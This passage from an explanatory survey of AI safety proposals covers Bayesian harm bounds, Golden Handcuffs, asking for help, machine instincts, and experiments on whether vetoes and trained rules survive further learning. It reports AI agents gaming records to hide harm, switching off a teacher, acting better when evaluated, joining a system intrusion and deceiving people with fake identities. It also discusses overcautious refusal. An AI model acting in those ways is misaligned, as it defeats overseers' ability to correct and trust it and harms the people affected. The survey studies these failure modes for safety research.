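One part of the proposal changes the training data. People write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, so a model that imitates their text may also imitate their purposes. A process called contextualisation therefore turns most sentences into records of who said what. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true. The model has to infer the Earth's shape from all the evidence. If the internet filled with flat-Earth claims, the model would learn more about the people making them, without necessarily changing its estimate of the Earth's shape.

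The proposal also rules out any training signal that depends on the consequences of the model's own predictions. A prediction can change what it predicts. Suppose a bank will fail if the system forecasts failure, because depositors will withdraw their money, but survive if it forecasts survival. Either forecast would prove correct, so rewarding accuracy after the event would not favor the harmless one. Scientist AI instead learns to answer questions such as "How likely is failure if the published forecast is 90%?" Ordinary code outside the model, which people can inspect, then chooses between forecasts that would both come true.

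A separate generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and the estimator assigns them probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the estimator has to be neutral, because nothing the generator produces takes effect without the estimator's approval.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous estimator, which they call a Predictor. Their guardrail compares the predicted risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it, and withholds the answer if the difference is too large. A Predictor is dangerous if its answers would raise the chance of a specified harm by more than a set amount despite this guardrail. The training loss is zero only when the Predictor matches the Bayesian posterior. At every step of training,

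P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

Training starts from a random distribution over Predictors. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss under that distribution, and C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. The chance of a dangerous Predictor is therefore at most R × C. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If C is also a billion, the bound is 1 and provides no guarantee.

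Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many errors that fit together. If a harmful plan needed the guardrail to underestimate the risk of 20 steps, and each error had an independent 10% chance, the probability of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm.

The theorem doesn't prove that either number is small, and errors in neural networks are often not independent. A Predictor with one mistaken idea of what is dangerous could underestimate the danger of all 20 steps. If that idea is simpler than the correct one, training's simplicity bias could favour it, which would make C large. As in the dispute about scheming, counting the possible networks is not enough, because training favours some over others. C accounts for these biases, but nobody has shown how to measure it for a large network.

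The paper also leaves out several sources of harm, including misuse, manipulated inputs, agents built on top of the Predictor, and uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even a perfect Predictor will miss it. The paper lists what contextualisation must achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a reward-seeking agent whose prior makes it cautious. The real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number the designer chooses. After a long run of high rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain from trying something new and, as far as it knows, a lot to lose.

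Suppose L is 999 and a familiar plan brings 0.8 per step. A new scheme would bring 1 per step, but the agent assigns a 0.1% probability to the scheme bringing −999 at every step from then on. The scheme has an expected value of 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 999 = 0 per step, so the agent keeps to the familiar plan. If the agent believed that the worst possible reward was 0, the scheme would be worth 0.999 per step and the agent would try it.

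A mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program, takes over whenever the agent's best plan has a predicted value of −1 or less. If p is the probability of receiving −L forever, the predicted value is at most

(1 − p) − pL = 1 − (L + 1)p.

The mentor is therefore certain to take over once p reaches 2/(L + 1), which is 0.2% when L is 999. The mentor only has to know a safe action, not recognise every dangerous one.

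The agent becomes wary of new events because it uses a universal prior. This prior covers every environment that a computer program can simulate, and halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in the program's length. One of these environments matches the agent's normal world until a certain door opens for the first time, and gives −L from then on. Until the door opens, this environment fits the agent's experience exactly as well as the normal world does. The shorter the description of a new event, the more weight the prior gives to environments in which that event leads to disaster.

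For an event that a program of K bits can recognise, Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy will never cause it before a mentor does, as long as

L ≥ 2^(K + C).

Here C is a constant that is the same for every event and unrelated to the C in the previous bound. A 20-bit event needs an L of about a million times 2^C, and each extra bit doubles the required L. The protection therefore works best for catastrophes that are simple to describe. It also weakens with repetition, so once an event has happened often enough, the agent may cause it too.

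Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as the best mentor, or better, at almost every step, while the share of time that mentors are in control falls towards zero, though this can be very slow. In their main theorem, a mentor takes over at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and stays in control for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, mentors are in control about 70% of the time around step one million, 26% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion.

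The method does not distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may also prevent achievements that are beyond every mentor. Its guarantee assumes that the mentors never cause a catastrophe themselves, even when they take over in a situation the agent has created. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without these restrictions, and that a mentor might be unable to stop it. No computer can run the agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not yet tested an approximation.

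### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Practical systems need a less demanding way to recognise that a situation is new. In the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that designers should accept distribution shift as inevitable and train agents to notice it and ask for help. More training cannot settle every case in advance. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty worktop has no evidence about whether it may break a vase placed there. Constant human supervision would be too slow and expensive, so the agent should request it when needed. Until help arrives, it should do nothing or follow a safe fallback policy.

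Plaut's group tested this in the game where an agent had learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. They put the coin in a random place and let the agent hand over to an expert for the rest of the level. Two simple methods worked best, one in which the agent asked for help when its most probable action had a probability below a threshold, and one in which it asked at random with a fixed chance at every step. More sophisticated detectors, including an ensemble, were no better than choosing at random which levels to hand over.

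Giving the agent a fixed chance of asking for help at every step probably works because an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level longer and so has more chances to ask. As Plaut points out, this depends on the wrong goal being harmless. If reaching the right-hand wall had killed the agent, help would often have come too late.

The group also gave language-model agents the option to quit a task. They tested 12 models on 144 simulated tool-use tasks, and another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. A prompt that listed when to quit, for example when the agent could not rule out harmful consequences, raised average safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. A prompt that only mentioned the option raised safety by 0.17. The group did not compare these prompts with one that asked for caution without mentioning quitting, so the option itself may not explain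 the gain.

Plaut also describes two theorems about errors that an agent cannot undo. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 1 forever and another to a reward of 0 forever, and no agent can tell them apart beforehand. An agent cannot learn which is which by trial and error without risking a reward of 0 forever. But if a mentor can demonstrate the right action, and what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, there is an algorithm for which the average shortfall in reward and the rate of asking the mentor for help both fall towards zero.

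The other theorem covers an agent with no mentor that can abstain for a reward of zero. Suppose acting earns 1 in the most familiar situation, and the reward falls by at most 2 per unit of distance from it. Acting is then safe up to a distance of 0.5, and loses at most 1 at a distance of 1. The agent can explore within a limited radius to learn where its policy still works, and a longer deployment justifies a larger radius. This requires an exact measure of unfamiliarity and rewards that never drop suddenly, but a single wrong character in a computer command can cause a sudden drop.

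A misaligned agent might conceal its uncertainty. Plaut accepts this and intends the approach as part of training an agent to be aligned, not as a way to detect one that is already misaligned.

### When the truth has too little prior weight

The harm bound and Golden Handcuffs both require the true hypothesis to have enough prior weight. If the bottle holds an explosive and the robot has no hypothesis that covers this possibility, no cutoff will include it. More data may not help either, as we saw with the earlier learner that excluded rates below 50%. The theory that best predicts ordinary observations can still be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

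Bengio and colleagues reply in the 2026 paper that their hypotheses can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, so a correct one should be among them. But a prior that covers all of these hypotheses has to give most of them very little weight. If the weight halves with each additional bit of length and the true theory takes 100 bits to write down, its prior is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A 95% guarantee from the 2024 bound would then need an α below 4 × 10⁻³².

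Data would eliminate many wrong theories even at that level. A theory that starts with the same weight as the truth, but gives each observation half the probability that the truth does, is eliminated after about 105 observations. But a theory that differs from the truth only in situations nobody has tried will remain until someone tries them. For almost any new action, there can be a theory of this kind in which the action leads to disaster, so the guardrail would block nearly everything new. Golden Handcuffs uses the same effect deliberately. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues listed excessive caution as an open problem and suggested that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

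Exact Bayesian inference is also infeasible, because nobody can list all theories of the real world, let alone search them for the most alarming plausible one each time an agent proposes an action. The 2024 paper suggests training a neural network to estimate the posterior, but the guarantee applies only to the exact posterior, and an agent may find the network's errors. Suppose the network wrongly approves one in 1,000 harmful plans. If an agent tries 1,000 such plans and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that the network approves at least one.

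In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that approximation errors do not give the Predictor an incentive to steer events, and that designers can add safety margins and have it abstain when it is very uncertain. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about hidden aims but a weaker one to the worry about plain mistakes, because a network can be confidently wrong and so fail to abstain. Ebtekar and Cohen cite research suggesting that neural networks succeed because they approximate a universal prior. If so, designers may be able to adapt existing training methods to build something like Golden Handcuffs.

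### A poor prior as a safety problem

That hope depends on how good a neural network's prior is. According to *notes on learning the prior*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that naively fitting a network to data uses the wrong prior and that this is a safety problem. Suppose every husky in the training photographs stands on snow. A network may learn that a picture with a white lower half shows a husky. A person would find this rule absurd even without knowing what a husky looks like.

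Christiano worries that a poor prior would put a system meant to serve what people really want at a disadvantage. Such a system often needs answers to the questions that the prior gets wrong, while a system with a simple, easily measured goal may rarely need them. A poor prior also makes training more likely to favour networks that contain a better reasoner, which may have goals of its own. Christiano expects the same problem with the universal prior, because some of its programs simulate goal-directed reasoners that could predict well until a wrong prediction served their goals.

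His proposed remedy is to learn a prior closer to a human one. A text Z sets out background assumptions about the world. People judge how plausible Z is and what it implies about each example, and networks learn to imitate those judgements. Training then looks for the Z that maximises

log P(Z) + Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z),

where xᵢ is an example, such as a photograph, and yᵢ is its label. If people give "huskies look like wolves" a prior 10,000 times that of "huskies are pictures with a white lower half", and both fit the photographs equally well, the first wins by the same factor. But people can read only a short Z, so a longer one would require help from AI systems. A network might also give the answers people would give only because doing so served some other goal.

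Bengio and colleagues defend a broad prior that favours short descriptions. They argue that this prior is neutral about outcomes and that mechanisms that could sustain a complicated harmful plan make up only a small part of it. They also require the system to state its reasoning in sentences people can inspect, but concede that some internal beliefs might never appear in words.

A small initial share does not fully answer Christiano, because a hypothesis that predicts better gains weight with every observation. One that starts at a billionth of a rival's weight and gives each observation a 10% higher probability overtakes the rival after 218 observations. A misleading hypothesis could not keep outpredicting the true theory, but it could match the true theory's predictions for as long as that suited the reasoner. The worst-case rule offers some protection, because as long as the true theory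 passes the cutoff, a misleading hypothesis can raise the estimated risk but cannot lower it below the true theory's estimate. A Predictor that averages over hypotheses lacks this protection, because a misleading hypothesis with enough weight can pull the average down.

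## How strong a built-in safety rule must be to survive learning

Developers often train a system further after building in a rule against risky actions, and the new training may weaken the rule by rewarding the system for breaking it. A more capable system also has more to gain from acts that the rule forbids. Animals learn all their lives and still keep drives such as hunger and fear of pain, so several researchers have proposed giving machines something like an instinct.

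### Proposals for machine instincts

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, set out a design for an autonomous agent in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The agent uses a learned world model to predict the results of possible actions, and chooses the sequence with the lowest predicted cost. For a state s, the cost is

C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s).

The intrinsic costs ICᵢ play the role of pain or hunger. The designer fixes them, and LeCun made them unchangeable by learning to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. The trainable costs TCⱼ learn to predict future intrinsic costs. Another module sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ to suit the task.

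LeCun later called this approach objective-driven AI and added guardrail objectives, which every plan must satisfy whatever the task. In 2025 he named submission to humans and empathy as the main guardrails, along with many simpler ones, such as a rule against running people over.

The design does not specify how a fixed cost would detect a person or an injury. The cost depends on the world model for this information, and the world model keeps learning. If the 40th number in the model's description of a scene stands for injury today, further training may move that information elsewhere, and the unchanged rule would then respond to something else. The formula is also a weighted sum, so unless the guardrails are strict constraints, a large enough decrease in one cost can outweigh an increase in another.

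In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes presents a theory of the brain that suggests how fixed drives might keep working while knowledge changes. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up about 96% of the brain's volume by his estimate and starts with almost no knowledge. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify its circuits. It reacts to simple signals, such as a sweet taste or a burn, and its reactions train the rest of the brain. Other circuits learn to predict these reactions from whatever the cortex currently represents. After a person has eaten a few cakes, the sight of a cake box triggers the reaction, although no gene describes a cake box. If the cortex changes how it represents boxes, the predictors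 can learn again, because the steering subsystem still produces the reactions that train them.

Byrnes considers it an open problem how such a system produces compassion, which depends on what someone else feels. A learned goal can also outweigh an innate drive, as it does in people on hunger strike, so copying the brain's design would not by itself make a rule unbreakable.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has proposed since August 2025 that developers give AI "maternal instincts". BetaKit reported that, at a conference in Toronto, he cited a baby's control over its mother as a model of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one. He wants developers to stop thinking of AI as an assistant that obeys. In August 2026 he said that AI systems must "care about us more than they care about themselves" (Egan, *Godfather of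 AI*, CNN).

*¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (Magdaleno, 2026) reports Hinton's view that even a system able to rewrite its own code should not want to remove its built-in drive. This requirement goes beyond protecting the drive from being changed by learning. Similarly, a mother may wish she could sleep while her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer.

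He has not described a mechanism, and in Toronto he called the idea "the best I can do here, so far". IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligent system put human safety first.

### A penalty, a multiplier and a veto

Any such drive needs a rule for when caring for someone conflicts with a larger reward. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, compares three forms this rule could take. Suppose a person asks an agent for a glass of water. The agent earns a reward of 3 for bringing it. If the agent carries on with its own task instead, it earns a reward of r, but the person goes thirsty.

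With a penalty of 10 for ignoring the request, the agent compares 3, the value of bringing the water, with r − 10, the value of ignoring the person. If r is 12, ignoring the person is worth 2, so the agent brings the water. If r is 14, ignoring the person is worth 4, so the agent ignores them. The penalty works only if the forbidden act is worth less than 10 more than the permitted one, which here means r must be below 13. At exactly 13 the two acts tie. A penalty of 1,000 raises the limit to 1,003. As with impact penalties, the designer therefore has to limit the rewards. If every act is worth between −M and M to the agent before the penalty, the penalty has to exceed 2M, so for values between −5 and 5 it has to exceed 10.

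A multiplier g, between 0 and 1, shrinks the value of the forbidden act instead. In a single choice with g = 0.1, the agent ignores the person once 0.1r exceeds 3, so once r is above 30. Over a longer period, the multiplier also shrinks the value of everything that follows the forbidden act. If V is the value of carrying on as a helpful agent and γ is the discount factor, the agent compares

3 + γV with g × (r + γV).

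A helpful agent still does its own task between requests, so V rises if the task gives more reward at every step. In Balogh's example, where γ is 0.95 and a request arrives half the time, any multiplier up to about 0.936 therefore holds however large the task's reward per step. But a one-off reward does not raise V, and a large enough one overcomes any multiplier. A multiplier of 0.5 holds against a one-off reward of up to 36, a multiplier of 0.01 up to 3,391, and a multiplier of one in a million up to about 34 million.

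A multiplier can also make a forbidden act more attractive when values are negative. If the permitted act is worth −3 and the forbidden one −10, multiplying the forbidden act's value by 0.1 raises it to −1, and the agent chooses the forbidden act.

A veto removes the forbidden act from the agent's options before the agent compares rewards. Balogh proves that only a veto always prevents the forbidden act if the rule leaves the values of permitted acts unchanged and those values can be any numbers.

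| Form | Value of a forbidden act worth t | The rule holds if |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty c | t − c | t exceeds the best permitted value by less than c |
| Multiplier g | g × t | g × t is below the best permitted value |
| Veto | none, because the act is unavailable | the list of permitted acts is right |

A designer can get the same protection by rescaling all the values. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) always lies between 0 and 1. If forbidden acts score σ(t) and permitted acts score 1 + σ(t), a forbidden act worth a million scores no more than 1, while a permitted act worth −2 scores 1.12. The agent makes the same choices as with a veto, because both methods put permission before reward.

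### Learning what to forbid

How well a veto works depends on how well the agent judges which acts to forbid. Balogh studied how an agent network (the "child") could learn this judgement from a teacher network (the "mother") and keep it once the teacher was removed. In his small simulated world, a few people become thirsty from time to time, and the agent has two steps to answer each request. It can give water, do its own task or replace the water, which is sometimes poisoned.

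The designer writes a fixed list of harms. An act scores 1 if it does no harm, 0.2 if it lets a request expire and 0 if it poisons someone. A learned measure estimates these scores, and the veto removes every act below 0.5. If no act reaches 0.5, the agent must take the one with the highest score.

The scores must also account for what an act makes impossible later. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the agent does its own task now, it harms nobody at that step, but in the last step it can only poison the person or let the request expire. Doing its own task therefore scores 0.2, and only replacing the water passes.

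An earlier version, trained on immediate harm alone, failed a test whose criteria Balogh had registered in advance. Some of the criteria were badly chosen. For example, one required less harm than any agent could achieve in that world. He reinterpreted the results afterwards and found no avoidable harm in four of the five runs. In the fifth, the agent kept putting off requests until it could no longer help safely.

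The measure receives one of 27 roles instead of a person's name. Each role describes whether the person needs help, the state of the water, the time left and how the act relates to the person. The measure learns one value per role, much as a convolution uses the same weights at every position in an image. The values it learned with two people also worked with 128, and Balogh found no unsafe permission among 144,646 combinations of situation and act.

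The teacher's training shows how a rule can appear to be learned and still be wrong. Balogh at first weighted the teacher's errors by how often the learner was choosing each act. This weighted error fell to one in a million, but the error over all combinations of situation and act, including those the learner was not choosing, was 13–27%. A learner that changed its behaviour would have received bad judgements on the acts it had just begun to try. Training the teacher on unchosen acts as well removed the discrepancy.

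### Keeping the rule during further learning

In Balogh's design, the agent's reward trains its policy but never its measure of harm, which learns only from what happens to the other person. He tested this separation with a faulty teacher that was too cautious about one kind of act and too permissive about another. A learner with a frozen measure kept both faults, while one whose measure learned from people's outcomes corrected both. When the measure also learned from the agent's reward, it lost the excess caution, but the agent exploited the gap in four of five runs. A designer can therefore let a rule be corrected without letting reward weaken it, by controlling which signals can change it.

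Misleading signals can still wear the measure down. Suppose a fraction f of its training says that every act is fine and so should score 1. The score for letting a request run out then moves from 0.2 towards

0.2 × (1 − f) + f = 0.2 + 0.8f,

which reaches the veto's threshold of 0.5 when f is 37.5%. In Balogh's test, the rule held for all 1,500 steps at 35%. At 40% it failed at step 27. Across the runs where the rule failed, wrong choices became noticeable only 129 to 535 steps later, when the policy had found the newly permitted act. During that time the agent's behaviour gave almost no sign that the protection had gone.

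The training signal also has to come from what really happened. In another test, Balogh gave the agent an action that hid a neglected person from the records. When the agent's measure was trained on the records, the agent took this action at almost every step and caused 22 times the unavoidable level of harm, while the records showed none. When the measure was trained on the person's actual state, harm stayed at the unavoidable level.

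In those tests the 27 roles were fixed inputs. Balogh then let the network's internal representation change, which is the difficulty LeCun's fixed costs face. After each proposed training step, a program tries to refit the layer that judges acts. It accepts the step only if the refitted layer gets every required judgement right by a set margin, without using very large weights. Otherwise it tries a smaller step or rejects the change.

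To stress-test this, Balogh used a second small world in which the agent answers requests with words, one of which causes harm. He trained three networks to represent the harmful word and a harmless one almost identically. In one run, the program accepted 48 training steps, some of them shortened, and rejected the other 72. Without the program, two of the three networks forbade every act in some situations, and the third permitted the harmful word in 18 cases.

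The protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes across both worlds. These included 270 speech episodes, all of which they completed without saying the harmful word. An agent with no veto caused avoidable harm from 144 of the 162 starting situations. The veto reduced the agent's average return on its own tasks from 68.7 to 22.7.

These counts are weaker evidence than they may seem. The 486 episodes come from only 162 starting situations, each run with three networks, and every episode ends within two actions. Balogh's theorem also guarantees the result if its assumptions hold, so the experiment mainly checks that the program works as intended.

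The assumptions are demanding because the agent needs a correct model of consequences, a list of harms written by people and a complete set of roles. The 27 roles are already insufficient when two people ask at the same time or water is limited. Balogh leaves recovering such roles from ordinary language to later work. A check that preserves required judgements will also preserve any that are wrong.

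The program that checks updates and the veto itself must also stay out of the agent's reach. Balogh has no general result on whether an agent would choose to keep them, as Hinton hopes. In one discouraging calculation, an agent that can switch off its teacher during training gains by doing so whenever the reward for helping is less than about 82% of the reward for its own task. The veto doesn't prevent this, because the list of harms covers only harm to the people being served.

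### When the rule is mistaken

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study what happens if the designer may have chosen the wrong rule. In their model, many copies of an agent face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule. The environment then rewards one choice. Copies that made it multiply, and the others disappear. If the environment rewards the task 80% of the time, a single copy does best by always choosing the task. But if every copy does so, all of them disappear the first time the environment rewards following the rule. The population grows fastest in the long run when 80% of the copies choose the task.

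Brennan and colleagues find the same weakness in fixed weights as Balogh does in penalties. They consider an agent that chooses the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(a × task stakes − b × conduct stakes))),

where the designer fixes a and b in advance. In their example environment, the best weights are 2.18 and 2.98. At conduct stakes of 2.5, people never want the agent to break the rule, yet it does so more than half the time once the task stakes exceed 3.4.

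Their alternative is a soft bias that learns from experience. It uses the Beta prior from the earlier example of a 20% event. After n encounters with a situation, in k of which people rewarded the task, the share of copies that choose the task is

(1 + k) / (1 + β + n).

β is the prior's weight on good conduct. A larger β makes the rule harder to unlearn, and an infinite β is a veto. Brennan and colleagues calculated the probability that a deployment of 100 copies survives 139 encounters with the situation.

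| Strength of the rule | People never reward the task | People reward the task 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | below 0.01% | 92% |
| β = 100 | below 0.01% | 31% |
| β = 10,000 | 25% | 0.1% |
| β = 1,000,000 | 98.6% | 0.1% |
| Veto | 100% | 0.1% |

The two columns use different definitions of failure. In the first, the deployment ends if any copy commits a single violation, as when a regulator withdraws a product. In the second, the deployment ends if people reward the task and none of the 100 copies has chosen it. With a very strong prior, the deployment survives under the second definition only if people don't reward the task in any of the 139 encounters, which has a probability of about 0.1%.

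The near-certain failure in the second column depends on this severe assumption. A company whose assistant wrongly refuses one request in 20 will lose customers, but the company is unlikely to delete every copy after the first refusal. Brennan and colleagues show that if copies that refuse can still multiply somewhat, always refusing may be the best policy even when people occasionally reward doing the task.

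The analysis also covers what happens if developers later train the agent in a test environment that rewards only the task. If β is 1 and people rewarded conduct in all 100 of the agent's earlier encounters with the situation, it takes 100 contrary encounters before half the copies choose the task. But if an evaluator checks one copy at each encounter, a violation is more likely than not within the first 12. With 1,000 earlier encounters, it takes 1,000 contrary encounters before half the copies choose the task, and a violation is more likely than not within the first 37. Ten times as much good training therefore delays the first violation only about threefold. With 100 earlier encounters and a β of 10,000, the first violation is likely within about 119 contrary encounters.

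Forgetting removes most of this protection. If the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, seven contrary encounters are enough to reverse its behaviour, however long the earlier training lasted. A mixture prior is no safer. Even if the designer gives 99% probability to the hypothesis that people never reward the task, the first reward eliminates that hypothesis and leaves the agent with the weaker prior that remains.

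Experiments with small neural networks gave similar results. A network that kept training on its whole history as well as on new examples violated the rule 12% of the time after 21 contrary encounters per situation. Networks trained only on the newest examples violated it more than 97% of the time after 3.5 encounters. Another network had an extra input that marked the situations in which people never reward the task. When the task stakes were twice as high as any in training, this network broke the rule 43% of the time, compared with 8% for the same network without the marker. Marking where a rule applies therefore does not ensure that a network will follow it in unfamiliar conditions.

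### Dispositions trained into language models

The safety behaviour of current language models comes largely from training. Developers write instructions that give some rules priority over a user's request, and reward answers that people or other models prefer. Brennan and colleagues point out that an instruction to refuse counts as a prohibition in their sense only if the model has zero probability of breaking it.

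A common training method rewards preferred answers while penalising departures from an earlier version of the model. If the earlier model gave the forbidden answer with probability p₀, the formula that Brennan and colleagues use for the trained model's probability p can be written as

p / (1 − p) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × e^A.

Here A is the extra reward for the forbidden answer, scaled by how strongly training optimizes for reward. If p₀ is 0.1%, an A of 5 raises the probability to 13% and an A of 10 raises it to 96%. The probability would stay at zero only if p₀ were exactly zero, but a language model normally gives every next word at least a tiny probability. A trained disposition is therefore a soft bias, even when the instruction behind it is absolute.

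Training data can also change a disposition without mentioning it. Balogh cites experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which one language model acquired a trait from another by training on its outputs, even though the outputs were only number sequences or computer code. This happened when the two models had the same starting point or behaved alike. Removing harmful text from the training data would not prevent this.

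Further training of a model cannot weaken a rule in a separate program, such as the checks on tool calls described earlier. A trained disposition can extend to cases nobody listed, but it is hard to verify how far. Hinton warns of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests, in which a system recognises when it is being evaluated and behaves better.

Evidence from 2026 shows that these dispositions do not hold reliably. Brennan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation that summer in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, and Egan reports that an Anthropic model used fake identities to deceive real people without being told to. In the OpenAI case, investigators also recorded agents that refused or held back, but did not establish how the agents had acquired either kind of behaviour.
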